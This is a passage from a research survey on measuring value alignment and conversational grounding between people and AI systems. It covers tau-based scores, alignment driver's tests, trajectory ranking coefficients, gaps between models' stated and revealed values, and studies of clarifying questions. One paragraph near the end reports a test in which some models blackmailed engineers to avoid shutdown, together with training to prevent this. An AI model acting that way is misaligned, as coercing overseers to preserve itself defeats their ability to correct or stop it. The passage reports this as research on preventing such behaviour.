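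This could account for some of the difference between commanders with and without explanations, because the scouts' own estimates were also better in the explanation groups. It is less likely to account for the difference between full and brief explanations, since the scouts in those groups learned about equally well. However, full explanations described the changes in the scouts' weights, which gave commanders part of the answer to the slider question. A fairer test would check whether commanders knew how the scouts' estimates were wrong at the moments when they were wrong. Yuan and colleagues have made their data public, so someone could run this test without repeating the experiment.

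### Same ranking, different choices

Kendall's tau uses only the order of the goals. In the first row below, the commander and the scouts rank the goals identically, but the commander prefers two units of the second goal to one unit of the first, by 0.60 to 0.40, while the scouts prefer one unit of the first, by 0.70 to 0.30.

| Commander's weights | Scouts' weights | Tau | Same choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
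| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 | No |
| 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28 | −1 | Yes |

In the second row the rankings are exactly reversed, but the weights are so close to equal that both partners would prefer two units of any goal to one unit of any other. So tau can be perfect even when the partners seriously disagree, and as low as possible when their differences rarely matter.

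Ties can also lower tau when the scouts' estimates are almost perfect. Suppose a commander gives time, devices and exploration 0.33 each and resources 0.01, and the scouts estimate 0.34, 0.33, 0.32 and 0.01. Three of the commander's six pairs of weights are ties, which count as neither agreement nor disagreement in the formula, so tau is only 0.5. A common version that adjusts for ties gives 0.71. At least two of the seven assigned sets of weights contained ties, so some of the gap between the reported scores and 1 may not reflect mistakes in the estimates.

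One could instead compare the weights directly, for example by adding up the absolute differences and halving the total. This gives the share of importance that would have to move from some goals to others for the weights to match. This share is 0.30 in the first row and 0.08 in the second, which fits the choices much better than tau does. The sliders already record percentages, so one could compute this score without asking new questions.

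Even close weights don't guarantee good choices. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) describes a robot that must trade a short path against a smooth one. The user weights the two equally. One estimate of the user's weights is 0.4 and 0.6, and another is 0.6 and 0.4, so both are equally far off. For one destination, the first estimate produces a path only 0.08 points worse than the user's best, while the second produces one 0.52 points worse. For another destination, the first estimate's path is 0.17 points worse, and the second's is as good as the user's best.

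This happens because behaviour can change abruptly as weights change. A small shift may send a robot around the other side of an obstacle, while a much larger one elsewhere may leave its path unchanged. Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved that unless two sets of weights are identical, their similarity puts no general limit on how much reward the user can lose. In their simulations of three kinds of task, with both the true and estimated weights drawn at random, the average correlation between weight similarity and reward was only 0.41 to 0.45. Random estimates include many bad ones, so the figure might differ for a system that had learned from someone.

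In the thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) used an experiment with people to test four measures of how well a person's and a system's reward functions match. A factor analysis separated similarity in features and weights from similarity in policies. Anyone comparing weights therefore also has to check what the system does.

### Assigned values and a fixed list of goals

Assigning weights to users gives researchers a known right answer. If they had instead asked commanders for their own priorities, a mismatch might have come from a commander's inaccurate answer rather than from the scouts. But assignment also removes much of the difficulty of value alignment, because the commanders could read their weights off the screen, whereas real users may not have settled theirs. The experiment therefore shows how well people can communicate priorities they have been given, which is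 easier than having to work them out first.

The assigned weights also stay fixed. Tsoi and colleagues point out that people's objectives aren't static, and a commander whose scout has been distracted by gold for ten rounds might start to care more about time. In this game, that change would count as the commander's error.

The partners also had the same list of four goals from the start. If a commander had cared about something else, such as keeping the scouts together, a score based on the four goals would not have reflected that disagreement, even if it caused most of the rejections.

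*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that most earlier work has the human supervise the robot as a worker or demonstrate ideal behaviour for it. The scouting game follows this pattern because only the commander's weights count as correct. By contrast, *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) gives the human and the robot separate reward functions and treats neither as the true one. If the commander and the scouts had separate reward functions, the distance between the scouts' estimate and the commander's weights would no longer show what the scouts pursue, so researchers would need to measure that separately.

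Yuan and colleagues suggest that better alignment can improve a team's results, but they left its effect on task performance to future work. Their experiment doesn't show that raising tau from 0.2 to 0.5 made the missions go better, and Wilde and Alonso-Mora's results are a reason not to assume it did.

### Later studies

No one seems to have published a replication of the two-way experiment. In *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI*, an article from BIGAI, the Beijing research institute where some of the team worked, the researchers say they want to extend the method to physical robots and to partners who share many tasks. Later studies have pursued parts of this plan but measured only what the system learns about the user.

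*In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the scouting study, describes a household robot that uses a language model to learn how someone likes chores done, from instructions and from changes the person makes to its work. The researchers supplied the preferences, such as laying everything flat on the table instead of stacking it. They scored learning by how close the robot's wording of a preference was in meaning to the original, with identical meaning scoring 1. In simulated table-tidying with boxes and cylinders, the method scored 0.95, compared with 0.47 for a version whose prompt left out the material on learning preferences.

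This shows that a robot can learn a stated preference from corrections, which is useful in a home. It is much weaker evidence about priorities, because the robot didn't have to estimate how much the person would give up for a flat arrangement. Text similarity would also be a risky way to score such an estimate. "Care before consistency" and "consistency before care" use the same words, so they might get a high score even though they rank the values in opposite orders. Li, Jiao and colleagues also didn't ask what people thought the robot had learned.

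In *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026), participants set their own priorities. Ten public safety experts, with a median of 13.5 years' experience, directed a simulated drone search for a missing backpacker across 39 square kilometres of mountains. They marked places to visit or avoid, added instructions such as "go north of" a landmark, and chose which features, such as trails or streams, to prioritize. The software then inferred how much each kind of feature mattered and showed the most valuable areas on a map.

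Their score compares a list for the person with a list for the software. Each list contains the features that matter and the order of each pair of features. The score is the number of items the lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Suppose an expert cares only about trails and streams, in that order, while the software infers trails, streams and then woods. The lists share two features and one ranking, out of three distinct features and three distinct rankings, so the score is 3/6, or 0.5. Unlike tau, this score falls when the software adds or misses a goal.

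The average score was 0.43 when the experts chose and ranked features from a list the software could use, but 0.18 when they wrote down whatever mattered to them. Peaks and ridges were the most common features they listed that the software couldn't represent. Some experts misunderstood the open question, and one listed footprints, which weren't on the map, so the lower score probably exaggerates the mismatch. Still, the gap suggests that a measure can leave out a lot when researchers choose the goals in advance.

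The experts had also kept adding to their inputs until they were satisfied with the map, so their approval didn't mean that the software's weights matched their priorities, even for the features it could represent. Ray and colleagues did not ask them to estimate those weights, so the study can't show whether the experts noticed the mismatch and accepted it or missed it.

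## Testing a system's values through its rewards, choices and stated priorities

Researchers often can't directly compare the weights a user and a system give to different values, because most users couldn't write theirs down and many systems have no list of weights to show. Instead, they have tried asking systems to choose between options, comparing how a person and a reward function rank the same behaviour, and comparing people's stated values with those in models' responses.

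### A driver's test for robots

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) proposes a "driver's test" for values, a short set of questions that a person can put to any robot to find out whether it is aligned. The test can be much shorter than methods that try to learn a robot's whole reward function because it only has to establish whether the robot is aligned, just as a driving examiner only has to decide whether someone drives well enough.

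Brown and colleagues define alignment by how much the user loses. A robot is ε-aligned if, from every possible state *s*:

V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε

Under the user's reward function, V\*(s) is the total reward the best possible policy would earn from that state, and V(s) is the total the robot's policy would earn. If ε is 0, the robot must always do as well as possible by the user's standards. The robot's own weights don't appear in the definition, so a robot whose weights differ from the user's can still be perfectly aligned if the difference never changes what it does.

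As an invented example, suppose a delivery robot crosses a yard with paved tiles and grass tiles. The user loses 1 point for every paved tile the robot crosses and 3 points for every grass tile, because the grass is newly sown. The robot has its own weights, *p* for a paved tile and *g* for a grass tile, which the tester doesn't know. Doubling both weights would change none of the robot's choices, so the tester can think of each possible pair as a direction on a compass. Three questions rule out most of the directions:

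| Which is better? | User's answer | What must be true of a robot that agrees | Directions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paved tiles or 5 paved tiles | 2 paved | 2p > 5p, so p is negative | 50% |
| 4 paved tiles or 2 grass tiles | 4 paved | 4p > 2g, so g < 2p | 7% |
| 1 grass tile or 4 paved tiles | 1 grass | g > 4p | 3% |

Any robot that passes rates crossing a grass tile as between two and four times as bad as crossing a paved one. If the yard offers no other kinds of choice, all these robots will take the routes the user wants, whether their ratio is 2.1 or 3.9. A fourth question, comparing two paved tiles with two grass tiles, would add nothing because every remaining robot would give the same answer. Brown and colleagues' method removes such redundant questions. In their example of an island surrounded by water, two questions were enough to test any robot. One checked that the robot preferred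 reaching its goal to wandering over more land, and the other that it preferred land to water.

The test has to count a tie as a wrong answer. Otherwise a robot with both weights at zero would pass, even though it might take any route.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the robot always does what is best under its own reward function, that the tester knows the user's reward function, and that both functions are weighted sums of the same features. Suppose the delivery robot's reward function also penalizes puddles, which the user doesn't care about. The robot could answer all three questions correctly and then, after rain, cross the new grass to avoid a puddle.

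Brown and colleagues reply that the features can be very complex, and that a robot can use methods like Bobu and colleagues' to detect when it lacks a feature its user cares about. But in the puddle example, the test lacks a feature that the robot cares about.

The guarantee also fails if the tester can only watch what the robot does. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, because a robot that acts partly at random may happen to act correctly every time. For example, a robot that acts correctly 90% of the time would pass 20 independent checks about 12% of the time.

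The tester can still choose the checks well. In grid worlds, Brown and colleagues tried checking the situations where a wrong action would have the worst consequences, but this produced many repetitive questions. Checking actions along especially informative routes took fewer questions and was almost perfectly accurate.

Brown and colleagues had a program ask users who can't state their reward function which of two car manoeuvres was better, and then built a test from the answers. In a first trial with a simulated person, the best tests classified every set of robot weights correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions the simulated person had answered. In a pilot study with real people's answers, the test was 72% accurate. How good that is depends on how many of the candidates were aligned, because if 70% of them weren't, a test that failed everyone would be 70% accurate.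 Still, the drop from 100% suggests that real preferences are much harder to turn into a reliable test than simulated ones.

### Comparing rankings of behaviour

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trying to earn reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely a reward function matches a person's judgements of good and bad behaviour. A driver's test, by contrast, gives a pass or a fail and mostly concerns the best behaviour in each situation.

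Their measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, starts with a set of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did from start to finish. A person ranks them from best to worst. The reward function also ranks them, by the total reward each would earn, with later rewards discounted. The coefficient is the version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties:

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

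P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ranks as tied, and Y is the number that only the person ranks as tied.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. One option has a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash.

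| Behaviour | Total reward | Rank by reward | Rank by a typical person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Five of the six pairs are in the same order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. The reward function would have to penalize a crash by more than 90 points to rank the gamble below staying parked.

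This car could pass a driver's test if a safe trip were always possible, because it would always choose the safe trip. The flaw would appear only on an icy day, when it had to choose between a risky trip and staying at home. Muslimani and colleagues add that a system still learning a task behaves less than ideally much of the time, so how the reward function ranks that behaviour also matters.

The coefficient is also unaffected by some differences that don't matter. For example, doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. Adding bonuses for progress, a common training aid, also leaves it unchanged if the bonuses cancel out over the whole trajectory and the trajectories in each comparison have the same starting conditions.

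### Does the coefficient help people choose?

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions. The agent had to find food and water in a small grid world, and could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants saw 12 trajectories that an expert had supposedly ranked, and tried to pick the reward function that best reflected the expert's preferences. A choice counted as a success if agents trained on the chosen function did better than those trained on the other.

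| What participants saw | Success rate | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 0.65 | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| Also the coefficient | 0.93 | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| Also the coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 0.95 | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

The improvements in success and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. Without the coefficient, 55% of participants chose no better than chance, though three of the 11 made no mistakes.

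The sample is small, but every participant tried all three conditions, so differences in skill between people can't explain the results. A bigger limitation is that no expert ranked the trajectories. The researchers ranked them by how long the agent avoided hunger, and used the same criterion to decide which reward function was better. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people who already have a correct ranking. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient may mislead if a ranking doesn't reflect what someone believes. The times in the table also don't include producing a ranking.

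The score also depends on which trajectories are ranked. In this task, scores based on 12 varied trajectories correlated highly with scores based on 1,200, which is encouraging because ranking 1,200 by hand is impractical. But a sample of similar trajectories could miss serious disagreements elsewhere. Even with a good sample, the coefficient gives every pair equal weight. With four trajectories, swapping either the best two or the worst two lowers it from 1 to 0.67, although only swapping the best two changes what the agent will aim for.

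Finally, the coefficient evaluates a reward function, not the system trained on it. If the system learns something other than what its reward function favours, a perfect score won't reveal the mismatch.

### The same priorities or the same actions

The person being tested can also be the user. In their 2021 paper, Sanneman and Shah proposed four ways to assess how well someone understands a robot's reward function:

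| Assessment | What the person does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Describes what the robot considers and how much each factor matters | Overlap with the robot's features and their order |
| Feature selection | Picks the relevant features from a list and weights them | The same overlap |
| Preference questions | Picks the best of several routes | Share of correct answers |
| Best demonstration | Shows the best route under the robot's reward function | Reward of the person's route divided by the highest possible reward |

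Ray and colleagues' drone study used the same kind of overlap score. The first two assessments cover features and weights directly, while the last two cover the resulting behaviour.

Sanneman and Shah then set out to validate measures of this kind in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (2023). Sanneman's thesis did this with the factor analysis that separated similar weights from similar policies. Factor analysis identifies scores that rise and fall together. Suppose people who do well on measure A usually do well on B, and people who do well on C usually do well on D, but scores on A and B do little to predict scores on C and D. The simplest explanation is that the four measures reflect two underlying qualities.

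Sanneman calls the two components feature alignment and policy alignment. Feature alignment is how similar the person's features and weights are to the system's, that is, whether the same things matter to both. Policy alignment is how similar their policies are for a given reward function, that is, whether both would choose the same actions.

A person can understand a system's values without being able to predict its behavior, and vice versa. A rescue coordinator might know exactly how much a drone values trails, streams and woods, yet be unable to work out which valley it will search first, because planning a route across a mountain range is hard. The two assistants that kept Fridays free for different reasons acted alike for a year, so someone could have predicted what they would do without knowing their priorities. The coordinator needs to see some planned routes, while someone who is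 wrong about the drone's priorities needs to be told what they are.

The distinction is a reason not to add all the assessments into a single score, as the 2021 paper proposed. Someone who scores 0.9 on both feature assessments and 0.3 on both behaviour assessments gets a total of 2.4, and so does someone with the opposite results. However, some of the separation between the components may come from the format of the questions. People who are good at describing things may do well on any assessment that asks for a description, regardless of how well they understand the robot.

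The demonstration score varies with a task's total reward, even when the person makes the same mistake. In the yard example, the best route might lose 3 points and the person's route 4. Dividing −4 by −3 gives 1.33, so the worse route scores above the supposed maximum of 1. Adding a 10-point bonus for completing the delivery makes the score 6/7, or 0.86, and a 100-point bonus makes it 0.99. Scores are therefore comparable only between tasks with similar totals.

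A high score on the 2021 assessments shows that the person understands the robot, but they may still disagree with it. To measure whether their values match, the person's answers have to express what they want.

Sanneman's thesis also reports experiments on how to explain a reward function. Giving people complete information tended to increase their workload. This fits the scouting game, where full explanations took commanders much longer than brief ones without helping the scouts learn more. Explanations that combined several features into a broader concept were a promising compromise, although the right concepts depended on the task and the user.

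### Asking people and models what they value

Researchers can give the same questionnaire to language models and people. *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) used 56 values from Schwartz's theory, such as honesty, wealth and social order. It covered four settings (healthcare, education, collaborative writing and the public sector) in each of seven countries. Four people for each setting in each country, 112 in total, rated how far an AI assistant should align with each value. Five language models rated the same values, with eight wordings of each question to reduce the effect of phrasing.

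The researchers averaged the ratings and reduced each average to "agree" or "disagree". They then calculated an F1 score, which here measures how well a model's disagreements match people's:

F1 = 2 × (values both reject) / (values the model rejects + values people reject)

The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 0.529 across countries. All five models scored lowest for India, with scores from 0.24 to 0.35. For instance, people often endorsed national security, while the models largely rejected it.

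These F1 scores sound worse than they are, because a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the answers were wrong. Suppose people reject 20 of 100 values, a model also rejects 20, and 10 of these are the same. F1 is 20/40, or 0.5, even though the model and the people agree on 80 of the 100 values. F1 is still useful because a model can't score well by agreeing with everything.

The questionnaire is also a poor test of one user's priorities, because it compares a model with the average of a few people. It covers each value separately, so it can't show which values anyone would sacrifice for others. Some participants thought that values such as wealth or devoutness were irrelevant to an AI. The models' stated values also may not predict their behavior.

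### When stated values and choices differ

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models. It compares the principles a model gives in answer to general questions with its decisions in concrete situations.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared models' stated values with their choices of action, using the same list of 56 values. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, religion and health, to make 132 scenarios. For every value in every scenario, they generated one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, for 14,784 actions in total. Seven models first rated how much they agreed with each value, then chose between the two actions in a separate task.

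| Model | Average F1 | Endorsed the value, chose against it | Rejected the value, chose for it | Mismatches out of 7,392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 626 | 427 | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.41 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.18 | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |

GPT-4o mini's F1 score for consistency is three times that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but their mismatch rates are only four percentage points apart. GPT-4o has the fewest mismatches but not the highest F1. Shen, Clark and Mitra note that 70% to 80% of answers were "agree", which tends to lower F1. The direction of the mismatches is more informative. When Claude Sonnet 4 was inconsistent, it had usually endorsed a value and then chosen against it, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost always rejected a value and then chosen in line with it. All these models are now old, so little can be inferred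 about current ones from the exact rates.

Some of the mismatches may come from flaws in the actions themselves, since annotators from relevant cultures judged only 88% of a sample correct. In one example, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to criticize members of its religious group publicly when it disagreed with them. That could be a failure of loyalty, or the model may have given honesty more weight in this case, as a person who values both sometimes would. To show that a model doesn't act on its stated priorities, researchers have to ask it how it ranks its values as well as which ones it holds.

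In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs from a list of 16 values, and used the answers to rank each model's stated priorities. They made a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas where values conflicted, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

The result depended heavily on which answers the models could give. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both tasks, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the questions about stated values, the correlation rose to about 0.7. The researchers left these neutral answers out of the ranking, so it reflected only comparisons in which the model picked a side. But when models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and for many of them the correlation fell to around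 zero or below.

A low correlation can therefore mean that a model acts against its priorities, or that it had no firm priorities and made some up because the test required them. If an assistant has no settled view on care versus consistency, the user should supply one. But if its choices contradict its stated view, the user should stop relying on what it says.

Telling a model which values to prioritize may not make it act on them, however. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking of values as an instruction before presenting the dilemmas. A few models became somewhat more consistent, but many became less so, including all the Claude models tested. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such instructions improved alignment by about 23% when they covered three values, but only about 4% when they covered six. So a user who writes a long list of priorities shouldn't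 assume that the assistant will follow it.

Even perfect consistency wouldn't show that a model shares its user's values, since both studies compare each model only with itself. An assistant that says it values consistency over care, and acts that way, would pass and still refuse the student's extension. But the user can learn from a consistency test whether the assistant's statements are good evidence of the values it pursues.

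### Whether a result carries over to new situations

A robot that passes the test in the first yard may fail in another that requires a new trade-off. Suppose a second yard offers a choice between five paved tiles and two grass tiles. The user prefers the paving, which scores −5, to the grass, which scores −6. A robot whose penalty for grass is 2.1 times its penalty for paving answered all three earlier questions correctly, but here it prefers the grass, which it scores at −4.2, to the paving, which it scores at −5.

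Brown and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, the results of a value alignment test can carry over to other environments. If two reward functions differ by no more than ε(1 − γ)/2 in any state, where ε is the tolerated loss and γ is the weight on future rewards, a robot that optimizes one will be ε-aligned with the other in every environment where those rewards apply. For a tolerated loss of 1 point and a γ of 0.99, the functions may differ by at most 0.005 in any state. They also prove that two specially constructed environments are enough to test a robot for all the others. But the tester has to know the user's reward for every state, design both environments freely, and see the robot's complete policy in each, which nobody can do for an assistant that answers email.

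For language models, the evidence comes from training experiments. In an earlier Anthropic test, models faced fictional ethical dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to prevent this in older Claude models. Training on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not results on separate audits of the models' behaviour. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though this was a different kind of problem. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

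A good score on the dilemmas alone therefore doesn't show whether the change extended to other situations. The experiments concern serious misconduct, but the same problem could easily arise with an individual user's trade-offs. If a developer corrected an email assistant on 500 requests for thesis extensions, its good record on the next 50 would be weak evidence about how it handles a disputed grade.

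In another experiment by Anthropic, researchers first trained models on documents describing different sets of values, then trained them all on the same preferences about cheese. When the models faced choices in unrelated areas such as art and transport, each tended to follow the values in its own documents. A test about cheese would probably not have revealed these differences.

A tester can at least choose cases where plausible sets of priorities would lead to different decisions, and include kinds of request that are new to the assistant. For the email assistant, these might include a complaint about a grade from a student who is ill, or a colleague's plea to skip a committee meeting. Some of these cases should stay out of training permanently, because once developers have corrected the assistant on a case, its answer no longer shows how it would have handled something unfamiliar.

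## Measuring whether a person and a model build common ground in conversation

Common ground exists only between partners, so researchers have to measure it by watching a person and a model work on something together. Tests of choices and stated values can't measure it because they examine a system by itself.

### A puzzle for two

The benchmark by Poelitz and colleagues adapts a puzzle that psychologists used with pairs of people. One partner, the Helper, sees a target pattern made of four pieces. The other, the Worker, has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and has to build the pattern without seeing it. The partners can communicate only by typing. The Helper can't see the 24 pieces, so a request for "the striped one" may fit several of them.

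Each pair solves a practice puzzle and then four more. All four solutions use the same pieces in different arrangements, so a pair that settles on a name such as "the spiral" can reuse it. Either the person or the model can be the Helper. In half of the sessions, the Helper gets a picture of the Worker's progress with each message and can spot a wrong piece at once. In the other half, the partners communicate only in words.

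| What the benchmark scores | How | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | The finished pattern is the same as the target or it isn't | Whether the pair succeeded |
| Words and messages | Simple counts | Effort, which should fall as the pair comes to share more |
| Noun phrases for the pieces | Software sorts them into those that only the person used, only the model used, or both used | Whether the pair has a shared vocabulary |
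| Dialogue acts | A language model labels each message | How the pair reaches an understanding |

There are four dialogue acts. Asking for the red piece at the top is a presentation. If the Worker asks which red piece the Helper means, that question is a clarification, and the Helper's answer that it has three stripes is a repair. "Done, what's next?" is an acceptance.

### Forty people and GPT-4.1

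Forty people in the UK solved the puzzles with GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Each combination of role and view had ten people.

Pairs built significantly more patterns correctly when the Helper could see the Worker's progress. They didn't improve significantly from the first puzzle to the fourth, with or without that view, although pairs of people in similar experiments usually do. With 20 pairs in each condition, a rise from 10 correct patterns to 14 could easily be chance, so the study can't rule out a modest improvement.

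The number of noun phrases that both partners used fell over the four puzzles, but the drop was significant only when they had a shared view. This is hard to interpret, because a pair that has settled on four names needs fewer phrases than a pair still trying out ten. A clearer result is that GPT-4.1 didn't shorten its descriptions as people do. It kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when "the checkerboard" would have been enough. Most of the noun phrases in the conversations were used only by the model.

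The most visible convention, referring to pieces by number, came from the model. GPT-4.1 needed the numbers to move the pieces and mentioned them in its messages. People without a shared view then began giving instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". This saved typing, but they had to remember the numbers or look them up. The model kept adding full descriptions, so the person did most of the adapting.

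Pairs without a shared view asked fewer questions and made fewer corrections, though Poelitz and colleagues had expected them to do more of both to make up for what they couldn't see. In one conversation, a person asked the model whether the last move was right. The model replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and went on to the next piece. In another, a person told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues describe this as forgetting, but the arrangement changes between puzzles, so a human Worker might also have waited to be told.

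With a shared view, human Workers asked for clarification less often as the puzzles went on. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people gave up because the model didn't build on their questions, whereas in pairs of people the same decline would be a sign of growing understanding. Because the number of clarifications would fall in either case, it is informative only alongside the success rate.

Poelitz and colleagues stress that their results concern GPT-4.1 and that other models may behave differently. Some results are also borderline. They report a significant fall in the number of words the model used as Helper without a shared view, but the F statistic was 3.91, below the usual cut-off of about 4.2 for the degrees of freedom they give.

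*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines whether grounding survives when an assistant that works with someone over many sessions compresses a conversation into memory and retrieves it later. For example, an email assistant's memory might keep the user's priorities but lose the record that the user had approved them.

### How often models ask

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared models with people in the same conversations. They took 100 conversations each from emotional support, language teaching and persuasion for charity. At each turn of the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. Another model then labelled the clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments in both the human and the generated messages.

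GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these acts. In the emotional support conversations, 28% of the human messages were follow-up questions, compared with 11% of the model's. People asked clarifying questions in 3% of messages, and the model never did.

Training on human preferences seems to be part of the cause. When the researchers trained an open model to produce preferred answers, its use of these acts became less like people's as training went on. In the training data, 14% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18% of rejected ones. This makes sense if raters judge one answer at a time, because a question looks less helpful than an answer until they see what follows.

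Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised follow-up questions from 11% to 42% of its messages in the support conversations, well above the human rate. The questions still often came at different points from the human ones. Frequency alone is therefore a poor target, because a model could match the human rate exactly and still ask about the wrong things.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) analyzed logs of real use. Users of ChatGPT and Bing Chat clarified in 6% of their messages, and the models in 2%. This threefold gap is between users and assistants, though the researchers present it as one between people and models. In a third set of conversations, a person played the assistant and also clarified in only 2% of messages.

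The corrections are better evidence of a problem. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages to models, but only 3% of their messages to the human assistants. The models also wrote more than the user had asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The tasks differed between the sets, which may explain some of the gap.

Misunderstandings tended to recur within a conversation. In one set of logs, 12% of users' first messages signalled a failure of understanding, but after one such message, the chance that the user's next message would do the same was 30%. An early misunderstanding might cause later ones, or some requests may be harder throughout.

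The same researchers built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests. Some need a clarifying question, some a follow-up, and some neither. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of that time averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from guessing. The models were right 96% of the time when no question was needed, but only 2% when one was. The researchers chose the requests with a program that predicts how a user will respond, so the answers counted as correct depend partly on its predictions.

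### Results from 2026

More recent studies suggest that models still have trouble judging when to ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask about it. If so, making models better at detecting ambiguity won't be enough to get them to ask.

*CONTRA* (2026) compares the questions programming agents ask with those a task requires. It uses an F1 score, which is high only if an agent asks most of the necessary questions and few others. Claude Code scored 9.6% and OpenHands 10.6%. A method that looks for questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour scored 19.9% with the same underlying model, which is about twice as high but still low.

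In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted to ask clarifying questions either asked them on every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead trained a model with two rewards, one based on whether the request was ambiguous and the other on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer.

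*CLEAT* (2026), another training method, produced a model that asked questions about 86% of vague instructions. Its decision whether to ask was correct 84% of the time across vague and clear instructions combined. Other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in how often this decision was correct, which is further evidence against using the number of questions alone as a measure.

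*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, sorts responses to ambiguity into those that ask a clarifying question, those that state an assumption and continue, and those that show no sign of noticing the ambiguity. Stating an assumption gives the user something to correct. In the email case, "I've assumed that equal treatment comes first" would have been useful to the user if the assistant had written it before sending the refusal.

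### Training for the whole conversation

If raters penalize questions because they see one answer at a time, one remedy is to score the conversation that follows. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, did this with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. For each possible reply, another language model played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward was the average score of these continuations:

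score = task success − penalty for length + rating for interactivity

For instance, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote one that also removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The trained model first asked about such details. Its reply contained no code, so it would score nothing if judged immediately, but it led to a better program two turns later.

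In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut time spent by 10.4% compared with the original. But some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given.

The researchers also tested the model, without further training, on questions about a text, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, versus 15% for GPT-4o, but answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, versus 96% for GPT-4o. If 10 in every 100 questions were ambiguous, the trained model would ask for clarification about 30 times, and only about 5 of those requests would be needed. GPT-4o would ask about 5 or 6 times but miss 8 of the 10 ambiguous questions. Which model is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

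Satisfaction is also weak evidence of common ground. *Is That Clear?* (2026) points out that clarifying questions both give a system information and affect how people judge it, and cites research in which the framing of a conversation influenced whether people felt understood. A user might rate an assistant highly for asking thoughtful questions without checking whether the answers changed anything.

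The simulated users in CollabLLM also started with a definite goal, such as reproducing a particular article with the model's help. The training therefore rewards the model for finding out what someone already wants, which won't help users who haven't settled their priorities.

### Whether descriptions converge

Poelitz and colleagues did not study pairs of people, so typing might explain some of their findings. Two other studies from 2026 compared pairs of people, pairs of models, and mixed pairs, all communicating by text.

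In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used ten Tangram figures. On each turn, one partner described a figure and the other picked it from a grid, without further discussion. The partners swapped roles after each turn and saw every figure five times. The model was GPT-5.

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) let partners converse freely. A director described 12 baskets in order, and a matcher had to find them among 16. Each of the 89 pairs did this four times with fixed roles. The model was GPT-5.2.

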